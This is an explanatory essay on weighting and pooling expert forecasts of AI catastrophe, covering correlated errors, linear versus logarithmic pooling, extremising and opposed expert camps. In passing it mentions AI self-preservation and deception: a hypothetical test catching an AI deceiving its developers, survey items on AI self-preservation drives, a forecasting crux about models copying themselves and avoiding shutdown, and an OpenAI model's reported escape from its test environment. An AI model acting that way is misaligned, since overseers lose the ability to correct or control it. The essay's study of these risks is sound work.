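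Disagreements about AI catastrophe have the same structure. The pessimist and the optimist also disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether training produces hidden goals and whether companies will notice warning signs. Suppose they disagree on six connected yes-or-no questions, and the official sides with the pessimist on five and the optimist on one. If she thinks each of her answers is 70% likely to be right, she should expect the pessimist to be right on 3.8 of the six and the optimist on 2.2. A colleague with the opposite opinions would use the same method and reach the opposite ratings. If the official thinks each of her answers is only 55% likely to be right, the expected scores are 3.2 and 2.8. Someone with little ability to judge these matters should therefore let her opinions affect the weights only slightly.

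*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who try to settle conflicts between experts won't reliably reach better justified judgements. An official who has to set a budget can't wait for a better method, but the paper's argument is still a good reason to avoid giving any person or group an extreme weight, and to prefer evidence that both sides would accept, such as public forecasts recorded before the events they predict.

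### Why numbers of people mislead

Goldman argued that the official can't avoid this problem just by counting how many experts agree. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, but once the official knows the guru's opinion, she learns nothing more from theirs.

The same is true of people who follow someone only some of the time. Suppose one expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, her endorsement raises them to 2 to 1. A second expert repeats 80% of what she says, whether or not it is true, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If he were equally reliable and worked independently, his agreement would raise them to 4 to 1. If he checked her work and was therefore 1.5 times as likely to agree with her when she was right as when she was wrong, it would raise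 them to 3 to 1. The official should therefore ask whether he would have noticed if she was mistaken.

For numerical estimates, she can express this as an effective number of people. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then (1 + (n−1)r)/n times the variance of one person's estimate. For m independent people, it would be 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

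m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

The table applies the formula to a group of five, the 59 leaders from the 2026 summit, and the 1,580 AI researchers in the 2024 survey. The correlations are illustrative.

| Average correlation of errors | 5 people | 59 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation (r) of 0.5, the 59 leaders count as about two independent people. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a million leaders would count as no more than two, and three people who worked independently would deserve more weight than all of them.

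Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing people's errors. A wide range of answers doesn't prove that r is low. Two people may give 20% and 80% and still both be too pessimistic, because they started from the same mistaken essay and adjusted its conclusion differently. The official has to guess r from how people formed their views, including whether they read the same authors, trained in the same places or used the same model of AI progress.

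The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts cancelled out some individual errors. But experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Combining the two groups could not correct this shared mistake, because any average of their figures, 24.6% and 9.7%, falls between them.

### Who joins and what they hear

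Shared errors can arise even if nobody copies anyone, because people's views affect which field they enter. Suppose 1,000 equally able people study the same arguments about AI risk. 50 of them put the chance of success at 50% and the other 950 put it at 98%, for an average of about 96%. If half of the worried people join the field but only 2% of the others do, the field will have 25 worried members and 19 unworried ones. A survey of its members would give an average of about 71%, even if everyone answered honestly.

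The 96% isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because people who leave may have understood the arguments less well, and people who stay may learn things that make them more worried. One participant in an online debate claimed that people become more pessimistic the more seriously they think about the question. Another answered that nobody knows how many people have examined the case for doom and rejected it, since those people have less reason to publicise their views. To separate the effects of study and selection, someone would have to ask people for their estimates before they started studying the question and again years later, including those who left. Selection may work in the opposite direction at AI companies, because people who expect their work to end in disaster have a strong reason not to take the job.

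Arguments go through a similar selection. Someone who finds a new argument for doom convincing may write an essay or start an organisation, while someone who finds it weak usually moves on to other work. A newcomer may then read ten essays for the argument and one against it, even if most people who examined it were unconvinced. At a company whose revenue depends on releasing models, the newcomer might instead hear mostly reassuring arguments.

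Opinions are easier to double-count when people don't disclose that they have deferred to each other. Suppose two researchers have independent impressions of 0.9 and 0.5. After talking, both move to 0.7 and publish that figure. A newcomer sees what look like two independent estimates of 0.7, although neither researcher arrived at it alone. If she defers to them and publishes 0.7 too, the next reader will see what look like three independent estimates.

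### Setting the weights

A weight is a person's or group's share of the total influence, so the weights must add up to 1. The official can set them in six steps:

1. Group people who share sources, employers or methods, and treat two groups as one if they depend on the same few authors.
2. Estimate the effective number of people in each group.
3. Correct an estimate if there is good evidence of habitual overconfidence, and keep the original figure beside it.
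4. Multiply the effective number by a factor for quality, based on knowledge of both sides' arguments, relevant credentials, interests and track record. Factors between 0.5 and 2 will usually be enough, given how weak this evidence is.
5. Write down the reason for each factor, and ask whether it would have seemed equally good if the group had given the opposite answer.
6. Divide each result by the total.

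The following example is invented.

| Source | People | Assumed r | Effective number | Factor and reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of proven forecasters | 30 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1: well calibrated, but know few of the arguments about AI | 0.47 |
| Safety researchers from one community | 60 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5: predicted AI progress better and can state both sides' arguments | 0.45 |
| Engineer who worked alone | 1 | – | 1.0 | 0.5: owns shares in an AI company | 0.08 |

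Weighting the groups by size would have given the safety researchers 0.66 and the forecasters 0.33. But the new weights depend heavily on guesses about r. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their effective number would be 7.7 and their weight would rise to 0.69. The official should run the whole calculation with both values of r to see whether her decision changes.

She should also write down in advance what would make her revise the weights, so that she can't reinterpret the results to suit her opinions. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, too little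 to justify changing the weights.

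## Formulas for averaging probabilities

Once the official has weights, she needs a formula for applying them. The common formulas give nearly the same answer when forecasts are close together. But forecasts of AI catastrophe are far apart, so the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of weights.

Suppose five people estimate the chance of success under the same effort condition and give 0.10, 0.30, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.999. The official trusts them equally, so each estimate has a weight of 0.2.

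### Four formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean. If person i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, it is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For the five forecasts this gives 0.62.

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are in order, here 0.75. If the weights differ, the official adds up the weights, starting from the lowest forecast, and uses the forecast where the total reaches one half.

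The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead of probabilities:

ln[p/(1−p)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1−p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ/(1−pₙ)]

The five forecasts have log odds of −2.20, −0.85, 1.10, 2.94 and 6.91. Their mean is 1.58, which corresponds to odds of 4.9 to 1 and a probability of 0.83. Averaging the log odds is equivalent to multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root, so many writers call this method geometric pooling, or the geometric mean of odds.

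Extremising pushes the pooled forecast further from 50% or another baseline. The simplest version multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, the five forecasts give log odds of 2.37 and a probability of 0.91.

The table shows how these results change in two cases. In the first, the most optimistic forecaster says 0.99999 instead of 0.999. In the second, she still says 0.999, but the official halves her weight to 0.1 and raises the other four people's weights to 0.225 each.

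| Formula | Original forecasts | Top forecast is 0.99999 | Top forecaster has half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised by 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

### Very confident forecasts

Raising the top forecast from 99.9% to 99.999% increases the linear pool by only 0.0002 and leaves the median unchanged, because the middle forecast is still the same. But it multiplies that forecaster's odds by about 100, from 999:1 to 99,999:1. The logarithmic pool takes the fifth root of that factor, about 2.5, so the pooled odds rise from 4.9 to 12.2. Moving one of the other forecasts from 9% to 91% would have about the same effect on the logarithmic pool.

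This would be reasonable if the forecaster had good grounds for saying 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Many people who estimate AI risk probably have no such grounds, since their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A few extremely confident answers matter even in a large group. If one person in twenty says 99.9999% instead of 95%, a logarithmic pool rises from 0.90 to 0.94. People who regard extinction as virtually certain can pull the pool just as hard in the other direction.

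Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds. If one person in a thousand says that success is certain and nobody says 0, the logarithmic pool is 1. Likewise, a single forecast of 0 makes the pool 0 if nobody says 1. If the forecasts include both 0 and 1, the pool is undefined, as it would be for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine forecasts from language models, uses the convention that the pool is 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1, and the reverse for 1. This is convenient in software, but an official who followed it would let one careless respondent determine the result.

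She could instead replace every 1 with a slightly lower number, but the result then depends on the number she chooses. If the fifth forecaster had said exactly 1, replacing it with 0.999 would give a logarithmic pool of 0.83, and replacing it with 0.999999 would give 0.95. Neither replacement is better justified than the other, so the linear pool or the median is safer for such data.

The logarithmic pool has an advantage when some people say 50% because they have no idea. A forecast of 50% has log odds of 0 and dilutes the other forecasts less than it would in an arithmetic mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that runs a language model five times on each question and records 50% when a run fails. If the four working runs say about 95%, the failed run lowers the arithmetic mean by about 9 percentage points but the logarithmic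 pool by only about 4.

### Learning before or after pooling

Suppose that after the five people give their forecasts, a test shows that a leading AI system deceives its developers. Everyone agrees that this result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so each person should divide their odds of success by 3. The official could pool these updated forecasts, or she could pool the original forecasts and divide the pooled odds by 3. It would be strange if the two methods gave different answers.

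With the linear pool they do. Pooling the updated forecasts gives 0.50, while updating the pooled forecast gives 0.35. With the logarithmic pool, both procedures give 0.62. In symbols, if oᵢ stands for person i's odds and L for the agreed strength of the evidence, a method has this property when

pool(L·o₁, …, L·oₙ) = L · pool(o₁, …, oₙ)

The logarithmic pool satisfies the equation because each person's L is raised to the power of her weight, and the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Extremising away from 50% removes the property because the exponents then add up to more than 1. With an extremising factor of 1.5, the official would get 0.67 by one procedure and 0.78 by the other.

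The property is less useful when people disagree about what the evidence means, as they usually do about AI. An optimist may think that catching a deceptive system shows that developers can detect deception. If L differs between forecasters, the official has no agreed update to apply to the pooled probability, and the forecasters have to revise their own probabilities before pooling.

### Dividing an outcome into parts

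The linear pool has a different kind of consistency, which the logarithmic pool lacks. If A and B can't both happen, the pooled probability of "A or B" should be the sum of their pooled probabilities:

pool(A or B) = pool(A) + pool(B)

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on LessWrong, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The logarithmic pool gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. The linear pool gives each outcome one third.

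Scaling the results up until they add to 100% fixes this, but it makes the answer for one outcome depend on how finely the official divides the others. With AI catastrophe, the difference can be very large, as a three-outcome example from Neyman and Roughgarden's *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* shows when applied here to AI. Suppose one researcher gives extinction 0.04% and permanent loss of control without extinction 49.98%, while another gives loss of control 0.04% and extinction 49.98%. Both give success 49.98%. If the official asks them only about success, every formula returns 49.98%. If she asks about all three outcomes and takes the logarithmic pool, success gets 94.6%.

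Neyman and Roughgarden argue that a result like 94.6% is sensible if both experts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. One expert must then have found strong evidence against extinction and the other strong evidence against loss of control, leaving success as the likely outcome. But suppose the first expert merely assumes that AI systems in control would have no reason to kill people, and the second assumes that they would. Both still give AI about a 50% chance of taking control, so it would be absurd to conclude that humanity is 95% safe. The linear pool stays at 49.98% however the official divides the outcomes.

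### The link with scoring rules

A scoring rule measures how far a forecast was from what happened. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

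Each of these scoring rules has a matching pooling formula. Suppose the official would otherwise pick one of the five people at random and trust her. If humanity succeeds, the random pick has an expected quadratic score of 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the linear pool. If humanity fails, the scores are 0.51 and 0.38. The linear pool is better by about 0.13 in both cases, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The logarithmic pool has the corresponding guarantee for the logarithmic score, where it is better by 0.58 in both cases.

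The guarantee compares the pool with a randomly chosen person, so it doesn't mean that the pool will beat the best person. The official must still decide which score reflects what she cares about. If catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.999 and 0.99999 for success both get a quadratic score of almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 11.5. The logarithmic pool suits an official who considers the second forecast a much worse mistake than the first.

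### Treating stated credences as evidence

In principle, the official shouldn't average forecasts at all. She should treat the fact that people stated certain credences as data, in the way a doctor treats test results, and update her own credence by Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this supra-Bayesian updating. If R stands for everything the forecasters reported,

odds(success given R) = odds(success) × P(R given success) / P(R given catastrophe)

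The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the reports. It must reflect how reliable each person is and how much their errors overlap. If people's answers depended only on their temperaments, the reports would be equally likely whether or not catastrophe could be avoided, so the ratio would be 1 and the official should ignore them.

A simple case shows how far this method can depart from averaging. Two researchers start from the same probability of success, π, gather independent evidence, and report odds of o₁ and o₂. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correct combination:

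combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1−π)/π

Suppose both researchers now say 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1. If they both started at 0.5, each has found evidence that tripled the odds, and the two sets of evidence together raise the odds to 9, or a probability of 0.9. If they both started at 0.9, each has found evidence that cut the odds from 9 to 3, and the two sets together cut the odds to 1, or a probability of 0.5. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.75 in either case.

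Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio for AI catastrophe, so pooling formulas serve as shortcuts. It is useful to know when they give the same result as the full calculation.

*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic pool exactly equals the probabilities people would reach if they shared everything they had learned. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities for all the ways the world might be. Each person then learns a true fact that rules some of them out, and everyone knows what kinds of fact the others might learn. Finally, each person announces her new probability for every possibility, not just for the event of interest. The weights can be any nonzero numbers that add up to 1. The linear pool with positive weights gives the same result only if everyone has learned the same thing.

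For example, suppose there are four equally likely possibilities. Ann learns that the fourth is false and gives one third to each of the others. Ben learns that the second and third are false and gives one half to each of the remaining two. Only the first possibility is compatible with both facts. The logarithmic pool gives it a probability of 1, because a zero from either person is a veto. The linear pool gives it 5/12 and spreads the rest over possibilities that Ann and Ben could together have ruled out. The vetoes are useful here because Ann and Ben base their zeros on facts, but they are a problem when people say 0 carelessly.

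In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg object that other formulas, such as one based on harmonic means, pass the same test. They add that people who announce a probability for every possibility usually reveal what they have learned, so asking for their evidence would be easier. If people started with different probabilities, the logarithmic pool mixes those too, which the official may not want.

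The result gives little support to pooling single numbers for AI catastrophe. If the official distinguishes only success and catastrophe, any fact that rules one out settles the question, so five different probabilities between 0 and 1 could not arise under the theorem's conditions. To use the result properly, she would need each researcher's probabilities for many detailed futures, and she would need to believe that the researchers had once agreed on the probabilities of all of them.

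Pettigrew and Weisberg also studied a case in which the logarithmic pool is close but not exact. You and a colleague start with the same beliefs about how biased a coin is. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in 100 other tosses. If you pool your probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, the result is what either of you would have believed after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Between you, you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool has the right centre but gives the evidence half the weight it should have.

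### The case for extremising

This understatement is the usual argument for extremising. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates it with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should now estimate the chance of heads at 2/3. Someone who had seen both tosses would estimate 3/4, so the average of the two people's estimates is too close to the starting estimate of 1/2.

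How far to extremise depends on how much evidence people share. If both had watched the same toss, 2/3 would already be right. But if five forecasters had started at 50% and gathered independent evidence, the official should multiply their odds together, which means extremising the logarithmic pool by a factor of 5. For the original five forecasts, that would give 0.9996. Since AI researchers read the same papers and run similar experiments, the right factor must be much nearer to 1 than to 5.

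Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that would be reasonably safe when the combiner doesn't know how the evidence overlaps. They imagined an adversary who chooses what each expert knows so as to make the combiner's method perform as badly as possible. With no limits on the adversary, no method can guarantee anything useful. They therefore assumed that the experts' information has diminishing returns: roughly, learning what one expert knows makes the others' knowledge less valuable. Under this assumption, which they call projective substitutes, the combiner should average the estimates and move the average away from the prior b, the estimate before anyone had evidence:

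estimate = b + d × (average − b)

For k experts, they derived the factor

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. With five experts, the method guarantees at least 41% of the improvement on the prior that someone with all the evidence would achieve. Plain averaging guarantees 34%, and trusting one randomly chosen expert guarantees 20%.

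All of this assumes that the experts update rationally from a common prior, and that the combiner knows that prior and wants to minimise squared error. The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail. Suppose one researcher knows whether a safety technique works and another knows whether companies will use it, and success requires both. Each fact may then be more valuable to someone who already knows the other.

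The theorem concerns averages of the estimates, but some forecasters have applied its factor to log odds. With a baseline of 0.5 and the factor for five experts, the theorem's method raises the linear pool from 0.62 to 0.68, while applying the same factor to the log odds of the logarithmic pool raises it from 0.83 to 0.92.

The baseline matters even more. If the official thinks the experts started from a 90% chance of success, then their evidence lowered their average, and extremising should make her more pessimistic. The linear pool then falls to 0.47 and the logarithmic pool to 0.78. Researchers can sometimes estimate a baseline from how often the answer to similar questions was yes. Nobody has a comparable frequency for existential catastrophes from new kinds of intelligence, and people disagree about whether the history of ordinary technologies can substitute for one.

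### How the formulas have performed

In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions. The linear and logarithmic pools did about equally well. His participants gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two formulas seldom differ much.

The statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues found a clearer difference in 2014, using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool had better Brier scores than either the linear pool or the median, and an extremised logarithmic pool did best. This study is the main reason extremising became popular. But the researchers found the best extremising factor after seeing the outcomes, so it may fit this set of questions by luck.

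Tests on Metaculus questions in 2021 supported the logarithmic pool but weakened the case for extremising. The table gives Brier scores from one analysis that weighted recent forecasts more heavily.

| Formula | All 856 questions | 330 more recent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.091 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The logarithmic pool ranked first in both columns, but its lead over the median almost disappeared in the more recent questions. The choice of weights affected scores more than the choice of formula. In a similar set of 847 questions, giving old and new forecasts equal weight raised the logarithmic pool's score from 0.116 to 0.130, an increase more than twice the gap between the best and worst formulas in the table.

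On the same 847 questions, extremising by 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and made the logarithmic score worse. In a later test on 899 questions, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, applied to log odds with a baseline of 50%, improved the Brier score more, from 0.116 to 0.111. With a baseline of 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes, the score was 0.106, but nobody could have known that share in advance. Extremising may have worked mainly because Metaculus users were underconfident before about 2020. As they became better calibrated, there was less to correct. The geometric mean of the probabilities, which had done best in the first Metaculus test, lost its advantage in a re-run, and a forecaster who had recommended it for some purposes withdrew his advice.

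More recent comparisons find that simple formulas differ very little in accuracy when the forecasts are similar. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a system that uses a language model to make ten forecasts for each of 1,610 questions. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast (lower is better). A further program that examined disagreements among the forecasts and tried to resolve them improved substantially on the simple mean. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used groups of thirty human forecasters from past tournaments, the median generally beat the mean, probably because outlying forecasts affected the median less.

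### Why these results may not carry over

The questions in these tests differ from the AI catastrophe question in ways that favour the logarithmic pool. Forecasts in the tests are usually only moderately spread out. In one simulation with groups of ten, the linear and logarithmic pools typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points when forecasts lay mostly between 10% and 90%, and by 0 to 18 points when forecasts ranged from about 0.7% to 99.2%. The pools differ by 21 points for the five forecasts above, so the choice of formula matters much more here than in most of the tests.

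Tournament forecasters also get feedback. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong scores badly, so she learns to say 99.9% only when she has good reason. The logarithmic pool relies on this habit. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without calibration, one expert who confidently gives almost no probability to what happens can make the pool's logarithmic score arbitrarily bad. No one who puts the chance of surviving AI at 99.9999% has had this kind of feedback on that forecast.

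The average score over hundreds of questions is also a poor guide to a decision that humanity makes once. A formula can get the best average by being slightly better than the others on most questions, even if it is badly wrong on a few. That is acceptable for a forecasting site, but an official deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction has more reason to worry about those large errors.

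### Should the logarithmic pool be the default?

In September 2021 a forecasting researcher recommended the logarithmic pool as the default, relying on Satopää's results, external Bayesianity and the linear pool's weak response to informed experts' evidence. Suppose an outsider gives success a probability of 0.9 and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.999. The linear pool is 0.949 and the logarithmic pool is 0.990. If the insider's evidence were ten times as strong and she said 0.9999, the linear pool would rise only to 0.950, but the logarithmic pool would rise to 0.997, cutting the remaining risk by about two thirds. The researcher thought a good formula should respond to the strength of the insider's evidence in this way.

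*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts are predicting the results of 20 coin tosses. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, slightly less than one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Her probability for that sequence is much less extreme, but she is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, a person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million might be relying only on the fact that new technologies rarely cause extinction, while someone who says 10% may have studied how AI systems behave.

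The essay also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 0.0000001%, the official should mostly want to know whether the first is right, because that possibility accounts for nearly all of the expected harm. The linear pool reflects that possibility by putting the risk at about 0.5%, whereas the logarithmic pool puts it at about 0.0003%.

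One commenter answered with a lottery example in which nine people say that a ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning, and a tenth person says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would wrongly imply that tickets are a very good investment. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. In reply, another participant described a case where the person who disagrees with the rest is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine calculate from the sequence's length that a match is extremely improbable, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

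Another commenter built a simulation in which all the experts watch the same evidence accumulate, but each stops watching at an unknown time. Those who watch longest tend to know the most and have the most extreme forecasts, so the logarithmic pool beat the linear pool under a wide range of settings. The essay's author first objected that these experts were overconfident, but then accepted that he had misunderstood the model. The simulation's author agreed that theoretical models are at best weak evidence about which formula works in practice.

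The defenders of the logarithmic pool have the better evidence for questions like those on Metaculus, but the essay's objections are more persuasive for AI catastrophe. The case for taking extreme forecasts seriously depends on the forecasters being calibrated and well informed, which the official cannot check. The forecasters who have followed AI longest also don't all become more confident in the same direction.

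### A rule for choosing

The official should choose by asking why the forecasts differ:

1. If she can estimate how likely the reports would be under success and under catastrophe, she should update by Bayes' rule and not average.
2. If the forecasters have a record of good calibration, including on very likely and very unlikely events, and differ because they have seen different evidence, she should use the logarithmic pool.
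3. She should extremise only if, in addition, the same group's pooled forecasts have been too cautious in the past and she can defend a baseline.
4. If she has many forecasts and suspects that some are careless, she should use the median.
5. If she has only a few forecasts and can't verify the extreme ones, or if people differ because they hold rival assumptions of which only one can be right, she should use the linear pool.

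Published estimates of AI catastrophe mostly fall under the last two. Tammet and colleagues warn that formulas can agree on which side of 50% a forecast falls while giving quite different probabilities, so the official should also calculate the logarithmic pool and see whether her decision would change. If it would, she can drop each forecast in turn to find which one is responsible. Without the forecast of 0.999, the other four have a linear pool of 0.53 and a logarithmic pool of 0.56. Nearly all of the original gap between 0.62 and 0.83 came from that one forecast, so the official would learn more by asking the forecaster to explain it than by looking for a better formula.

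## When the experts form opposed camps

Dropping one forecast at a time can show whether a single person strongly influences the result, but it reveals little when whole groups of experts see AI differently. Suppose 51 researchers give success a probability of 0.15 and 50 give it 0.98. The median is 0.15, but it would jump to 0.98 if one pessimist switched to the optimists' estimate. The mean is steadier, at 0.56, but it depends on how many people from each group happened to answer, and the official can't learn from it what to look for to find out which group is right.

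Groups like these are camps, whose members share assumptions and so give similar, correlated estimates. Two recent projects looked for camps among people who think about AI risk.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements formed two clusters, and experts who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others in that cluster.

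| Statement | Cluster | Share who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Controllable tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Controllable tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
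| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | Uncontrollable agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three professions differ little on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, but a lot on whether people could still turn them off. The comparison is rough, because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

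The clusters also group beliefs rather than people. Since 43% of respondents thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The survey describes two views of AI, but Field didn't report a probability of catastrophe for either cluster.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents also each read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other new technologies, and hardly changed their answers afterwards.

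### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023, for which it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided the field is.

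Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk up to 2100. The participants and organisers suggested about 250, and everyone made quick forecasts on the best 33 and longer ones on four.

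The groups barely converged. The concerned group's median chance of success rose from 75% to 80%, and the sceptics' fell from 99.9% to 99.88%. Six concerned participants became more optimistic, but three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring, not the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle, because in a final survey each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their academic opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

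The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently ruled over billions of living people would therefore count as avoiding catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on it might be misleading. The official therefore shouldn't treat the sceptics' 99.88% as an estimate of the chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe.

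Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as AI halving the population, the median probability of avoiding all of the outcomes was 60% among concerned participants and 70% among sceptics.

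The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

If governments enforced an international pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030, the median concerned participant would put the chance of success at 91%, compared with 78% otherwise. The sceptics' median would stay at about 99.9%, so the gap between the camps is about 9 percentage points given the pause, instead of 22. These figures may not reflect the effect of a pause alone, because Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants also considered what such an event would reveal about the world.

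### What the best near-term question could do

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment.

Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (who is concerned).

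| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success now | 99.8% | 77.1% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of success if yes | 99.78% | 69.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of success if no | 99.80% | 80.6% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between the two, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would narrow it, and both think a no is more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than now. Averaging the gaps in the table gives 21.7, and the two figures probably differ because the researchers' measure uses a logarithmic scale. Either way, the best question they found is expected to reduce the disagreement by only about one point.

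No question is likely to move the sceptics far. Someone who puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 99.9% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would lower her estimate to 99%, because the risk from that event alone would then exceed her total risk of 0.1%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the questions resolve in 2030, although some could resolve as yes earlier. The OpenAI model's escape from its test environment is relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it, since a yes requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. The question's wording is also open to dispute. One reader of the Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown means running spare copies on several cloud services or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Anyone who wants to score the camps on this question should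 decide which meaning applies before an evaluator reports.

### Treating camps as hypotheses

If two camps can argue for eight weeks without converging, the official can't wait for them to agree. But she can treat each camp's picture of AI as a hypothesis with its own chance of being right. The result is called a mixture:

P(success) = P(camp 1 is right) × P(success if camp 1 is right) + P(camp 2 is right) × P(success if camp 2 is right) + …

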